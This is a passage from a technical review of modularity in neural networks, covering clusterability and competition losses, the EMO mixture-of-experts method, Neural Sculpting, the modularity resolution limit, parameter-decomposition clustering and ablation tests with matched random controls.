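The results for language models are harder to interpret because Golechha and colleagues describe them in two incompatible ways. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small on Wikipedia text, then left one of its four modules on at a time and counted how many modules could make each prediction alone.

According to the main text, for most predictions in the modular model, only one or two modules could make the prediction alone, whereas three or four often could in the ordinary model. This would mean that training had divided the work among the modules. But according to an appendix, the counts refer to modules that failed. On that reading, three of the four modules could often make a prediction alone in the modular model, and no module could do so for about 1% of predictions, compared with about 30% in the ordinary model. Training would then have made the modules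 more interchangeable.

A separate test on one layer of the modular GPT-2 found that no single module was enough for 80% of predictions. This result is hard to reconcile with the appendix, though the two tests may have used different layers. These tests would need to be rerun before they could support a claim about how many modules GPT-2 needs per prediction.

Golechha and colleagues also fine-tuned Gemma, a model with about a billion weights, on questions from different areas of chemistry. Its modules hardly specialised in any area, with or without modular training, and the modular version performed worse. They conclude that their modules "do not yield the interpretability benefits that were expected", and suggest that they may have been looking for tasks at the wrong level of detail.

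### Making modules compete for inputs

Rossigneux and Haroun (2026), in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, retested the clusterability loss on two image datasets with 100 classes each and compared it with their own method. Their method also divides a layer into modules in advance, but it does not restrict the weights. Instead, the modules compete for each image, and the method keeps the activations of the most active module and sets those of all the others to zero.

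An extra loss term shapes the competition. The method converts the modules' levels of activity on image $x_i$ into probabilities $q(x_i)$ that add up to 1, and computes

$$L_{\text{route}}=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}H(q(x_i))-H(\bar q)$$

where $B$ is the number of images in a batch and $\bar q$ is the average of their probabilities. $H$ is the entropy, which is 0 when one module has all the probability and highest when every module has an equal share. Suppose there are two modules and two images. If both images go to the same module, the loss is 0 − 0 = 0. If both are split evenly between the modules, it is 0.69 − 0.69 = 0. If each image goes to a different module, it is 0 − 0.69 = −0.69, the lowest possible value. The loss therefore favours a clear choice for each image and equal use of the modules overall. It doesn't use class labels, although the network learns from them through the ordinary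 classification loss.

The table shows the results for one layer with four modules on ImageNet-100. Class information is the mutual information between an image's class and its most active module. It would be 1.39 if the class always determined the module and each module was the most active on a quarter of the images. For the last two columns, Rossigneux and Haroun assigned each class to the module that was the most active on the largest share of that class's images. They then switched off one module at a time and measured how many percentage points of accuracy the network lost on that module's classes and on the other classes.

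| Training | Accuracy | Class information | Loss on the module's own classes | Loss on other classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.77% | 0.036 | 32.22 | 21.64 |
| Clusterability loss | 57.67% | 0.049 | 37.40 | 15.50 |
| Competition | 57.84% | 0.649 | 22.38 | 11.39 |

Enforcing clusterability lowered accuracy by 1.1 points here. On CIFAR-100, the clusterable network scored 1.2 points higher than the ordinary one, a difference within the variation between runs. Rossigneux and Haroun write in their introduction that enforcing clusterability damages accuracy, but their own figures hardly support this.

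They put more weight on class information, where the competition loss does much better. This comparison is somewhat unfair, since the competition loss trains the network to have one clearly dominant module per image and the clusterability loss does not. Switching modules off is a fairer test. The gap between a module's own classes and the others was 10.6 points in the ordinary network, 11.0 with the competition loss and 21.9 with the clusterability loss. In the next layer, the gaps were 6.8, 18.2 and 13.9, respectively.

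The clusterability loss roughly doubled the gap in both layers, which seems to contradict Golechha and colleagues' conclusion that it adds no specialisation. But it also distributed the classes so unevenly that the four modules were equivalent to only 2.5 in one layer and 1.7 in the next, which makes these gaps hard to compare with the others.

In another experiment, Rossigneux and Haroun kept all modules active during training and applied the one-module rule only afterwards. The modules still responded to recognisable groups of classes, but they did not work reliably alone. A module seems to become sufficient only if the network has to run without the other modules during training.

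### Why ordinary experts make poor modules

Mixture-of-experts language models already run only part of the network at a time. Each layer has many small feed-forward networks, called experts, in place of a single large one. A router scores the experts for each token, and only the highest-scoring few process it. If these experts were modules, there would be no need to search for module boundaries.

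In ordinary models, the experts don't specialize cleanly by subject. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, ranked the neurons in six such models by how much they contribute on text from areas such as medicine, mathematics and code. Among the top 6.25% of neurons for each area, the overlap between two samples was 58% to 74% when they came from the same area and 15% to 24% when they came from different areas. The neurons for one area were concentrated in certain experts, but those experts also contained neurons for other areas. Keeping only the experts for medicine would therefore keep some neurons for other subjects and lose some that contribute to medical text.

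An obvious remedy is to reward specialisation during training. *Mod-Squad* (2022) does this with labels, by maximising the mutual information between experts and a set of known tasks. *ModuleFormer* (2023) replaces the tasks with individual tokens, so it needs no labels. *ModuleFormer*'s loss has the same form as Rossigneux and Haroun's, with tokens in place of images and experts in place of modules.

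This loss does not encourage the router to send tokens from the same text to the same experts. A router could minimize it by sending prepositions to one expert and verbs to another, and a text on any subject would then need both. This may be why Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) had little success with it in *EMO*. Their reproduction of *ModuleFormer* was no better than a standard mixture-of-experts model and became much worse with fewer than 40% of its experts. They were testing a competitor to their own method, but they note that *ModuleFormer*'s published results also show this decline, and that it was compared only with models that have no experts.

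### EMO: one pool of experts per document

EMO, which Wang and colleagues released in May 2026, makes all the tokens in a document share a limited pool of experts. Tokens in the same document are usually about the same subject, so experts that are often used together should come to specialise in related material.

For each token $t$, the router gives expert $i$ a probability $p_t(i)$. In a standard model, the token goes to the $k$ experts with the highest probabilities. EMO first averages the probabilities over all $T$ tokens in the document and keeps the $d$ experts with the highest averages as the pool $\mathcal{D}$:

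$$\mathcal{D}=\text{Top-}d\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}p_t\right)$$

It then sets the probability of every expert outside the pool to zero. For the experts in the pool, it divides each probability by their total $s_t$, so that they add up to 1 again:

$$\hat p_t(i)=\frac{p_t(i)}{s_t},\qquad s_t=\sum_{j\in\mathcal{D}}p_t(j)$$

Each token goes to the $k$ experts with the highest $\hat p_t$. Suppose there are four experts, a pool of two and one expert per token. A document has two tokens, with probabilities (0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.3, 0.2, 0.4). The averages are 0.3, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.25, so experts 1 and 2 form the pool. The second token would go to expert 4 in a standard model. In EMO its probabilities become 0.25 for expert 1 and 0.75 for expert 2, so it goes to expert 2.

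If the pool size $d$ equals $k$, every token in a document uses the same experts, and if $d$ equals the total number of experts, EMO is a standard model. Wang and colleagues first tried a fixed pool of 32 experts. That model scored 36.6% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, when it ran with 32 experts, but 33.6% with all 128 and 29.6% with eight. They therefore draw $d$ at random for each document, from $k$ to the total number of experts. This raised the scores to 37.0% with 32 experts, 38.1% with all 128 and 33.7% with eight.

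EMO also needs a different kind of load balancing. Mixture-of-experts training normally includes a penalty that stops the router from sending everything to a few favourite experts:

$$L_{\text{LB}}=n\sum_{i=1}^{n}f_iP_i$$

where $n$ is the number of experts the router can choose from, $f_i$ is the fraction of tokens that go to expert $i$ and $P_i$ is the expert's average probability. Suppose that one document divides its tokens evenly between experts 1 and 2, and another between experts 3 and 4. Within either document the penalty is 4 × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 2. Over both together it is 4 × 4 × (0.25 × 0.25) = 1, its value when the load is perfectly even.

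The usual implementation computes the penalty over only a few documents at a time. This pushes the network to use all the experts for each document, which is the opposite of what the pool is for, and it made EMO's training unstable. Wang and colleagues instead measure the load across a much larger batch, so the penalty favors using different experts for different documents.

Load balancing by itself seems to separate experts only slightly. *Beyond Magnitude* (2026) reports that in a model with eight experts and a different kind of router, load balancing lowered the average cosine similarity between the experts' routing weights from −0.004 to −0.026. The lowest possible average for eight experts is −0.143.

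### How EMO performs

Wang and colleagues trained EMO and a standard model on the same trillion tokens. Both have 14 billion weights, about one billion of them active for any token. Each layer has 128 experts, including one that is always on, and eight process each token. With every expert available, the two models scored as follows.

| Test | Standard model | EMO |
|---|---|---|
| Nine multiple-choice tests (average) | 63.9 | 63.1 |
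| Five tests with written answers (average) | 59.7 | 57.9 |
| MMLU | 42.4 | 42.8 |
| MMLU-Pro, a harder version | 19.3 | 18.5 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics problems | 13.9 | 12.0 |

EMO scores lower than the standard model in four of the five rows, although Wang and colleagues describe the two as matching. The GSM8K gap could be chance, since the test has about 1,300 questions and each score has a sampling error of about 0.9 points. However, EMO was behind on the same four measures when they trained both models on 130 billion tokens, so the pool probably reduces general ability slightly.

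In return, EMO's performance drops much less when most of its experts are removed. For each subject area in MMLU, Wang and colleagues ran sample questions through the model, averaged the routing probabilities and kept only the highest-ranking experts in each layer. The table shows how many points the MMLU score fell when the model was given no further training after the removal. The middle row shows a standard model that was trained with document pools only for a final 50 billion tokens.

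| Training | 25% of experts kept | 12.5% kept |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | about 10 | about 15 |
| Standard, then document pools | 3.5 | 6.9 |
| Document pools throughout (EMO) | 1.4 | 2.9 |

Guessing on MMLU gives 25%, so a fall of 15 points takes the standard model most of the way to chance. With an eighth of its experts, EMO still scores 39.9% on MMLU and 12.2% on GSM8K. The GSM8K score is about the same as with all its experts, but it drops to 6.9% with only eight experts. The choice of experts also matters, because performance quickly fell to chance when Wang and colleagues kept random ones. The middle row shows that a relatively short final phase of training removed more than half of the damage, which is encouraging for anyone who already has a trained model.

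Wang and colleagues have released both EMO and the standard model. No independent group appears to have replicated the results yet.

### Where EMO still uses labels

EMO's training doesn't use subject labels, but document boundaries provide some of the same information. They indicate that certain tokens belong together, but not what those tokens have in common. Wang and colleagues call the boundaries a "weak supervisory signal". Documents play much the same role in EMO as classes do in MODA, whose affinity term rewards similar activations for inputs of the same class.

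The signal is available for almost any collection of text, so using it takes far less work than labelling by subject. But tokens in one document also share a language, an author and a format, and experts could specialise in any of these. The signal also depends on how the collection's compilers split the text into documents. A long forum thread that covers ten subjects, for example, would count as a single document.

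Using the model requires labels again, and more directly. Selecting experts for biology requires example biology questions, so a person has to decide what counts as biology. A single prompt was enough to choose a good set of experts, although it contained several worked examples as well as the question. Without the worked examples, five prompts gave slightly worse results.

The published averages also leave out "other", the category for MMLU questions that fit nowhere else. Using the version trained on 130 billion tokens, Wang and colleagues found that EMO with 32 experts did worse on this category than a 32-expert model trained from scratch, but as well or better on the remaining subjects. They consider this evidence that EMO's abilities are localised, since no small set of experts would cover such a mix of questions. That is plausible, but it means the small losses in the table apply only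 to questions someone has already sorted by subject.

The user of EMO decides how many experts to keep, and the sets for physics and mathematics can overlap, so EMO doesn't produce a partition. Keeping only the selected experts shows that they are nearly sufficient for a subject, but not that they are necessary. Wang and colleagues suggest that developers could switch off the experts for gambling or risky biomedical knowledge. This would work only if the rest of the model couldn't make up for their absence, which the paper doesn't report testing.

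In a first experiment in replacing a part, they took out a set of 32 experts, trained it further on its own and put it back into the full model. The full model improved but did not do as well as the 32 experts had done by themselves.

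## Deciding how many modules there are and where they end

Filan and colleagues set the number of modules to 12, Golechha and colleagues usually set it to four, and Yu and colleagues tried five to twenty. Each time, the algorithm returned the number it was given, so the result is not evidence that the network has that many modules. Pan and Rajan could count the classes. Without classes, a researcher needs another reason to choose a number, and it helps to start with tasks simple enough that the correct number is known beforehand.

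### Boolean functions with known parts

A Boolean function turns one list of zeros and ones into another and can be built from simple gates such as AND and OR. In *Neural Sculpting*, Patil, Michael and Dovrolis (2023) designed such functions gate by gate, so they knew all the intermediate steps, or sub-functions. They looked for input-separable sub-functions, which draw on different inputs, and reused sub-functions, each of which passes its result to at least two later steps.

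Ordinary training left neither kind visible in the weights. In one function, outputs 1 and 2 depended only on inputs 1 and 2, and outputs 3 and 4 only on inputs 3 and 4. To measure how strongly a trained network linked an input to an output, Patil and colleagues multiplied the absolute weights along each path between them and added up the products. The links between outputs and the inputs they depended on were significantly stronger than the others in networks with one hidden layer, but not in networks with two or three, even though these deeper networks had learned the function perfectly. Paths between unrelated inputs and outputs presumably cancel each other out, which a sum of absolute values can't show.

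*Neural Sculpting* therefore prunes the network before looking for modules.

1. Estimate how much the loss would change if each hidden neuron were silent, remove the neurons with the lowest estimates and retrain. Repeat until the network can no longer match its original accuracy, go back to the last version that did, and continue in smaller steps.
2. Remove connections in the same way, starting with the smallest weights.
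3. Within each layer, describe each neuron by the list of later neurons it can reach, and group neurons with similar lists.
4. Join two groups in adjacent layers if nearly all the connections leaving the first go to the second, and nearly all those entering the second come from the first. For Boolean functions, "nearly all" means 90%.

Neurons have to be pruned before connections. When Patil and colleagues pruned only connections, they usually recovered a pair of reused gates but not the three densely connected gates before them.

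The third step has to settle the number of groups. It does so with a version of Q that uses distances between the neurons' lists instead of connections:

$$M=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\Big(A_{ii}-\Big[\sum_{j=1}^{k}A_{ij}\Big]^2\Big)$$

Here $A_{ij}$ is the share of the total distance that lies between groups $i$ and $j$, so a lower $M$ means a better grouping. Suppose a layer has four neurons. The first two reach the same later neurons, and the last two reach an entirely different set, so the distance is 0 within each pair and 1 between the pairs. Two groups give $M = 2\times(0-0.5^2) = -0.5$. Splitting one of the pairs raises $M$ to −0.375, so two groups are better than three.

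A single group always has $M = 1-1 = 0$, so even a poor division can score higher. Patil and colleagues add a separability test for cases where the whole layer may be one module or each neuron may be its own module. If two neurons each reach 6 of 12 later neurons, the expected overlap by chance is 6 × 6 / 12 = 3. The two neurons count as separable if they share fewer than 3.

Patil and colleagues trained 36 networks on each of four Boolean functions, varying the width, depth and random seed. The method usually recovered the known sub-functions when the network was deeper than the function. It worked better when more of the later steps reused a sub-function, and worse when two sub-functions shared more of their inputs. They also trained 36 networks to read two side-by-side handwritten digits, and the method found two completely separate modules in 33 of them.

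The method was less successful on a harder image task, in which the networks had to read two digits from 0 to 7 and compute three Boolean functions of their binary values. It usually found a module for each function, and in deeper networks it also separated the two digits. But it often put all the neurons in the middle layers into a single module.

The number of modules also depended on the network's depth, so the task alone doesn't determine it. One Boolean function had five levels of steps. Networks with at least that many levels developed separate modules for the early, intermediate and final steps, while shallower networks combined the intermediate and final steps in one module. The shallower networks computed the same function in fewer stages, so the combined module may well be correct for them.

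These are modules of the pruned network, which may work differently from the original. Patil and colleagues also used different thresholds for the Boolean and image tasks (90% and 60% in the fourth step). They knew the sub-functions, so they could check whether a threshold gave sensible results, but a researcher studying a language model couldn't make that check.

### Modular addition

Clear task labels are sometimes a poor guide to a network's parts. For example, adding hours on a 12-hour clock has twelve possible answers, but a trained network can use the same few calculations for all of them instead of a separate module for each.

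It turns each number $a$ into an angle $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/12$ and $k$ is a frequency, the number of times the angle goes round the circle as $a$ goes from 0 to 12. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, which the network can do with the identity

$$\cos(w_k(a+b))=\cos(w_k a)\cos(w_k b)-\sin(w_k a)\sin(w_k b)$$

and a similar one for the sine. Each possible answer $c$ gets the score $\sum_k\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, which is highest when $c$ is correct. With frequencies 1 and 5, the scores are as follows.

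| Answer | From frequency 1 | From frequency 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Wrong by one hour | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| Wrong by two hours | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

All other wrong answers score 0 or less, so the correct answer leads by 1. Without frequency 5, it would lead by only 0.13, whichever of the twelve answers was correct. This network has two parts, and each helps with every answer, so dividing it by answer would put a little of both parts in every module.

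Nanda and colleagues (2023) studied how a one-layer transformer does modular addition. Golechha and colleagues followed the same training procedure with their clusterability loss. Their transformer solved the task completely even though all its components became fully clusterable. The strengths of the frequencies in its representations of the numbers were very similar to those in Nanda and colleagues' network, so Golechha and colleagues concluded that it had learned the same algorithm.

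That comparison doesn't show whether each module handles its own frequencies. A direct test would be to switch off one module at a time and check which frequencies vanish from the output. The researchers fixed the modules before training, so there is no reason to expect one module per frequency.

In 2023, another group tried to separate the frequencies without specifying them in advance. They moved the weights of a small modular-addition network progressively further from their trained values, in directions based on the curvature of the loss. The circuits for all the frequencies survived at first, but further out one circuit broke before the others, so it could be isolated. The group thought this was the part of their work least likely to carry over to large models.

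### The resolution limit

Nobody has a list of the separate jobs involved in continuing a news article or other open-ended text, so there is no known answer to check against, and researchers often rely on the clustering score itself. Lange and colleagues choose the number of modules that gives the highest Q, as does Wang. But the highest Q can give the wrong number even when the modules are obvious.

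Fortunato and Barthélemy demonstrate this in *Resolution limit in community detection* with a ring of 30 cliques, groups in which every node links to every other. Each clique has five nodes and ten internal links, and a single link joins it to the next clique, so the ring has 330 links in total. Anyone looking at it would see 30 modules, but Q is higher for 15 pairs of neighbouring cliques (0.888) than for the 30 separate cliques (0.876).

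The problem lies in what Q counts as chance. The nodes of one clique have a total degree of 22, because each internal link counts twice and the clique has two external links. If one shuffled the links while keeping every node's degree, the expected number of links between two given cliques would be

$$\frac{22\times 22}{2\times 330}=0.73$$

Neighbouring cliques actually have one link between them. This is more than the expected 0.73, so merging them raises Q.

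The expected number of links between two cliques shrinks as the whole graph grows. In a ring of 20 such cliques it is 1.1, so the single link between neighbours is fewer than expected and the cliques stay separate. Adding ten cliques elsewhere in the ring would therefore merge two neighbours whose connections had not changed.

Fortunato and Barthélemy show that in a graph with $L$ links, two modules of equal size can merge even if only one link joins them, provided each has fewer than about $\sqrt{L/2}$ internal links. Modules with more links to the rest of the graph can merge at much larger sizes, up to $L/4$ internal links. Wang kept 1,051 links in a map of the attention heads in GPT-2 small. If we ignore their differing strengths, the lower limit is about 23 internal links, so any of Wang's five groups could contain several smaller modules.

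One partial solution is to multiply the chance term in Q by a constant. Any constant above 1.36 would separate the cliques in the ring of 30. But the researcher then has to choose the constant instead of the number of modules, and a value high enough to separate small modules may break up large ones.

Fortunato and Barthélemy recommend looking inside each module for further divisions. A pair of cliques taken out of the ring has 21 links, and splitting it in two gives a Q of 0.45. Splitting a single clique always gives a negative Q, so the process correctly stops at single cliques. *Scalable detection of statistically significant communities and hierarchies, using message-passing for modularity* (2014) reports a similar result on a ring of 24 cliques. In all three runs, its hierarchical algorithm first merged several cliques and then separated them at the second level.

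In a real network, each further division also needs a comparison with a null model, because a small module can split by chance.

### Coarse and fine modules in a language model

ULCMOD, Yu and colleagues' method for grouping neurons and texts together, requires the researcher to specify the number of modules. For the Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion weights, none of the method's scores gives a good reason to choose one number over another.

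| Modules | Average activation in the blocks | Objective (millions) | Topic accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.533 | 56.9 | 55.5% |
| 10 | 0.784 | 20.8 | 74.3% |
| 15 | 0.964 | 11.3 | 81.7% |
| 20 | 1.107 | 7.3 | 81.4% |

Neither average activation nor the objective peaks at an intermediate number of modules. Average activation is highest with the most modules, since smaller blocks can fit the data more closely, while the objective is highest with the fewest, because its balance score depends on block size.

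Topic accuracy levels off at 15 modules, including in the models with 1.5 and 7 billion weights. But the test uses seven topic labels, so choosing 15 on this basis would make the number of modules depend partly on labels. The test itself may also cause the levelling off. Once the modules distinguish coding from mathematics, separating two kinds of coding can't improve the accuracy much, even if the model processes them in different places.

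Yu and colleagues interpret the different numbers of modules as levels of a hierarchy. With ten modules, one covers algorithmic programming. With twenty, there are narrower ones instead, including one for analysing and debugging code and another for software and system programming. A general writing module is similarly replaced by modules for creative, formal and professional writing. The names come from a language model's summaries of texts that strongly activate each module.

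This is plausible, but similar names don't establish a hierarchy. ULCMOD finds the ten modules and the twenty in separate runs, so the debugging module's neurons need not come from the earlier programming module. Nearly all of them would in a true hierarchy, but only about a tenth would if the two partitions were unrelated and their modules were about equal in size. Counting the neurons the two modules share would show which case is closer.

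### Units with more than one job

A partition can have the right number of modules and still misplace shared units. Suppose a model needs neurons 1 to 4 for code and neurons 4 to 7 for prose. A partition must assign neuron 4 to only one module, say the prose module. The code module then can't handle code on its own. Switching off the prose module damages both abilities, so the prose module looks less specialised than it is. Even perfectly accurate measurements of the effects would not remove these errors, because they come from where the boundary was drawn.

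Shared units can also make two modules look like one. Patil and colleagues gradually increased the number of inputs shared by two sub-functions. When the overlap was large, the method often put the intermediate neurons into one module, even though the sub-functions still computed different things.

One solution is to give shared units their own module. In the example, neurons 1 to 3 serve only code, neurons 5 to 7 serve only prose, and neuron 4 serves both, so neuron 4 would get a separate module. This approach keeps the convenience of a partition and works well when a few jobs share a few units. But ten jobs have 1,023 possible combinations, and each could need its own module. Another solution is to let units belong to several modules, as MODA's rule does, although someone must then decide how much a unit has to contribute to count as a member.

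A third option is to divide the unit itself. If neuron 4 uses some of its incoming weights for code and others for prose, parameter decomposition could separate the two sets of weights. That would leave fewer shared units to assign to modules, but many more pieces to group.

### Counting the parts that stay in use

A method that splits a network into pieces must also determine how many pieces there are. That number means little if the method uses as many as it can. Transcoders have this problem because of feature splitting, in which a transcoder given more features tends to replace a broad one with several narrow ones. For example, a feature for dates might become one for each month, even if the model has no separate mechanism for March.

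Bushnaq and colleagues tested whether their adversarial parameter decomposition method, VPD, uses more subcomponents when it is given more. They decomposed their small language model four times, with about 19,500 to 156,000 subcomponents, or half to four times the number in their main experiment. Each time, between 6,500 and 7,000 subcomponents became active at least once in every million tokens. Transcoders, by contrast, used nearly all their features, whether they had about 4,000 or 32,000.

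The decompositions also stayed about as accurate, with about the same number of subcomponents active at once, so the unused capacity seems to have been unnecessary. Bushnaq and colleagues attribute this to the requirement that unneeded parts be removable in any combination, which penalises such splitting.

This is much better evidence for a natural number of parts than a score that rises or falls steadily with the number requested. But the count depends on how "in use" is defined. In their main results, Bushnaq and colleagues count a subcomponent as in use if its average importance is above one in a million. By that definition, about 10,000 subcomponents were in use in one of these four decompositions. They say average importance is more useful than counting activations, because many very small activations are meaningless.

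The count probably also depends on the training penalties. According to the paper's practical advice, penalizing frequently used subcomponents too weakly tends to produce fewer subcomponents, each with several unrelated functions. So the count is natural for one set of penalties, but it would be more convincing if it also held steady over a reasonable range of them. Even then, four runs could use the same number of subcomponents without finding the same ones.

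### Joining subcomponents into components

One mechanism may involve several weight matrices, so counting subcomponents doesn't give the number of mechanisms either. Bushnaq and colleagues propose joining subcomponents by minimum description length, the principle that the best model of some data is the one that gives the shortest total description of the model and the data.

This principle can settle where a group ends. Suppose we record which subcomponents the model needs for each token. Giving one name to two subcomponents that are always needed together shortens the record. If they are rarely needed together, the shared name is misleading for most tokens, and the corrections take more space than the name saves. Merging is worthwhile only while it shortens the whole record, so the number of groups follows from the data.

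Bushnaq and colleagues merge subcomponents into clusters hierarchically, with some randomness, using a parameter called alpha that the researcher must choose. They rarely used the clusters in their own analyses because single subcomponents were usually interpretable on their own.

Mayner's *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms* compares ten signals for grouping subcomponents. The report is unreviewed and comes from Goodfire, the company where most of VPD's main developers work. One signal, co-activation, groups subcomponents that the network needs on the same inputs. Another, Fisher similarity, compares how small changes to two subcomponents would alter the network's output. Mayner had predicted that Fisher similarity would do better.

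The comparison uses the adjusted Rand index, which measures how well two partitions agree about which units belong together. Let $n_1$ and $n_2$ be the numbers of pairs of units that each partition puts in the same group, $n_{12}$ the number that both do, and $N$ the number of all pairs. Then

$$\text{ARI}=\frac{n_{12}-n_1n_2/N}{(n_1+n_2)/2-n_1n_2/N}$$

The adjusted Rand index is 1 for identical partitions and averages 0 for random ones. Suppose six units are divided into {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6}, and unit 3 then moves to the second group. The original partition puts 6 of the 15 pairs together, the new one puts 7 together, and 4 pairs are together in both. The overlap expected by chance is 6 × 7/15 = 2.8 pairs, and the mean of 6 and 7 is 6.5, so the index is (4 − 2.8)/(6.5 − 2.8) = 0.32. Moving one unit can therefore change the index a lot in a small network.

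Mayner tested the signals on 20 decompositions of toy networks with known mechanisms, and on 27 artificial decompositions with a partition built into them.

| Signal | Toy networks | Artificial decompositions |
|---|---|---|
| Co-activation | 0.992 | −0.002 |
| K-FAC, which uses gradients and the activations entering each matrix | 0.248 | 0.314 |
| Fisher | −0.012 | 0.361 |

Co-activation was almost perfect on the toy networks and no better than chance on the artificial decompositions. Mayner discounts the second result because co-activation couldn't tell pairs from the same group apart from other pairs there, so it was not a working baseline. That is a reason to be cautious about Fisher's score, but it doesn't help a researcher who wants to use co-activation on a new model, because checking whether it works there requires already knowing the correct groups.

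These scores also depend on knowing the number of groups, because Mayner supplied the correct number for every signal. When scores were averaged over a range of group counts, co-activation's lead over Fisher on the toy networks fell from 1.00 to 0.48. Fisher was close to chance throughout, so most of the drop must come from co-activation finding worse partitions when the count was wrong. Choosing the wrong count can apparently remove much of the benefit of a good signal.

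Mayner chose the number of clusters for the 67-million-weight language model from the VPD experiments without using known groups. The test removed clusters from the model and measured the damage to its next-token predictions at a range of sizes. On 195 validation sequences, using 1,024 clusters resulted in the least damage, with a score of 0.0080, compared with 0.0094 for 512 clusters and 0.0107 for 2,048. Mayner then fixed the number at 1,024 and compared the signals on 196 other sequences, where co-activation again beat the alternatives.

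Keeping the final test data separate from the data used to choose the number is good practice, and other studies could easily copy it. But the candidates doubled at each step, so the best number could be anywhere between 512 and 2,048. The text also had no markers to show which document each sequence came from, so sequences from one document could have appeared in both sets. That would make the result look more general than it is.

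### A procedure for choosing

No single test settles the number of modules when the true division is unknown, but several partial tests can be combined.

1. Try a wide range of numbers, for example doubling each time. If the best result is at either end of the range, extend it.
2. For each number, repeat the clustering with different random seeds and different samples of data. When the data is text, keep each document within one sample.
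3. Calculate the adjusted Rand index between the repeats, and do the same for a null model. A partition that keeps changing is a poor basis for any claim about what a module does.
4. Compare the numbers on data that played no part in the clustering, using a score that needs no labels, such as how well the model's predictions survive when only some modules remain. Report the final result on a third set of data.
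5. If no number stands out, report several levels and measure how well they nest.

A stable division into modules can still be wrong, because an algorithm can make the same mistake every time. When Filan and colleagues asked for two modules, their networks probably split into early and late layers. That split could be stable without revealing anything new. ULCMOD's bias toward equal blocks could have a similar effect in every run. The null model helps detect these effects, because if the algorithm causes the agreement between runs, a structureless network would show similar agreement.

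The adjusted Rand index can't directly compare neuron groupings from separately trained networks, because the numbering of neurons is arbitrary. For a method like ULCMOD that also groups texts, one can run both networks on the same texts and compare the text groupings. With VPD, one would first have to match subcomponents from different runs by the directions they read from and write to.

Units that move between two modules from run to run are worth examining, because some may be shared by both, like neuron 4 in the example, while others may have no clear role. Reporting how often each unit lands in each module is more informative than keeping only the most common partition.

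For the fifth step, the share of each small module's units that fall inside a single larger module is a better measure than the adjusted Rand index, which understates how well the small modules fit inside the larger ones. In the ring, the 30 cliques fit perfectly inside the 15 pairs, so the share is 100%. The index between the two partitions is only 0.60, because the pairs put many nodes together that the cliques keep apart. Reporting both levels would describe the ring correctly and let readers use whichever suits their question.

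## Testing whether a group of units works as a unit

A partition can be stable across runs even if its modules have no specific function. To find out whether a module has one, a researcher has to switch it off and see what the network does worse. Class labels help the researcher choose which inputs to check. If a module recognises trucks, for example, removing it should lower accuracy on pictures of trucks. Without labels, the researcher has to decide which inputs the module should matter for, and the easiest choice makes the test circular.

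### Why the obvious test is circular

Removing a module's neurons and testing on the inputs where they are most active can make unrelated neurons look like a specialised module. These inputs are the easiest choice, and ULCMOD supplies such a set because it assigns both texts and neurons to each module. Suppose a researcher picks ten neurons at random, collects the texts on which they are most active, and sets the neurons to zero. A neuron with an activation of 3 changes by 3, while a neuron that was already silent doesn't change. The removal therefore tends to disturb the network most on those texts, even if the neurons are unrelated.

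Using new texts stops the researcher from mistaking chance patterns in the first sample for structure. But if the researcher again selects texts by the neurons' activity, the ten random neurons will again seem to specialise. The researcher therefore has to either select texts by some other rule or select them for the random comparison groups in the same way as for the module.

### A fairer test

1. Split the data in two, keeping each document whole, and find the modules on the first half.
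2. Before removing anything, fix a rule that assigns new inputs to modules. A rule about the text itself is best, such as "ends in the word *an*" or "shares vocabulary with the texts in this module's group".
3. On the second half, ablate each module and record how much the loss rises on its own inputs and on all the others.
4. Draw random groups with the same number of units in each layer and about the same level of activity, and ablate those on the same inputs. If the rule in step 2 relies on activity, apply it afresh to each random group.
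5. Compare the module's results with the whole spread of results from the random groups, not just their average.

The following figures are invented.

| What is removed | Rise in loss on own inputs | Rise in loss on other inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Module A | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Module B | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Matched random groups (average) | 0.40 | 0.40 |

A rise of 0.90 means the network gives the correct token only 41% of the probability it gave before (as a geometric mean). Module A is specific, since removing it does far more damage than removing a random group on its own inputs, and far less elsewhere. Module B is important but not specific, since removing it does nearly as much damage elsewhere, and the gap of 0.05 might well fall within the spread of the random groups. If it were tested only on its own inputs and without random groups, it would look like a success, because 0.50 is a large rise.

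The groups being compared have to be the same size, because removing more units usually does more damage, and come from the same layers, because some layers matter more than others. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) describes a related precaution of spreading the removed weights across all layers so that damage to one critical layer can't explain the result.

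It is easier to forget to match the comparison neurons for activity. In *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025), researchers switched off 5,228 neurons that they had linked to grammatical categories, which changed the category of the predicted next word in 41.2% of cases on average, compared with about 3.6% when they switched off equally many random neurons in each layer. The difference is big, but if most of the random neurons were nearly inactive on the test sentences, switching them off could hardly have changed the predictions. A stricter comparison would have used neurons that had no link to grammar but were as active as the grammar-linked ones.

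Even an easy control can overturn a result. *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026) reports that removing hidden states selected for their role in syntax lowered accuracy, but removing random hidden states lowered it by almost the same amount.

### Importance and coherence in image classifiers

In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021), Hod, Filan and colleagues applied spectral clustering to image classifiers, using either the weights or the correlations between activations to group the units. They split any cluster that spanned several layers into one group per layer. Their method centered on comparing each group with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer.

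The tests measure two properties of a group, importance and coherence. Importance is how much accuracy falls when the weights into and out of the group's neurons are set to zero, measured on test images that were not used to form the groups. Coherence is the extent to which the neurons respond to, or work on, the same thing. One measure of coherence is the difference in accuracy loss between the classes most and least affected by removing the group. Another uses an image generated to activate the whole group as strongly as possible. If one image can activate all the neurons at once, they probably detect related features.

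Each measure covers 20 combinations of network type and neuron-grouping method. The table counts the combinations in which a statistically significant number of groups did better than the random groups they were compared with.

| Measure | Combinations that passed |
|---|---|
| Importance | 19 of 20 |
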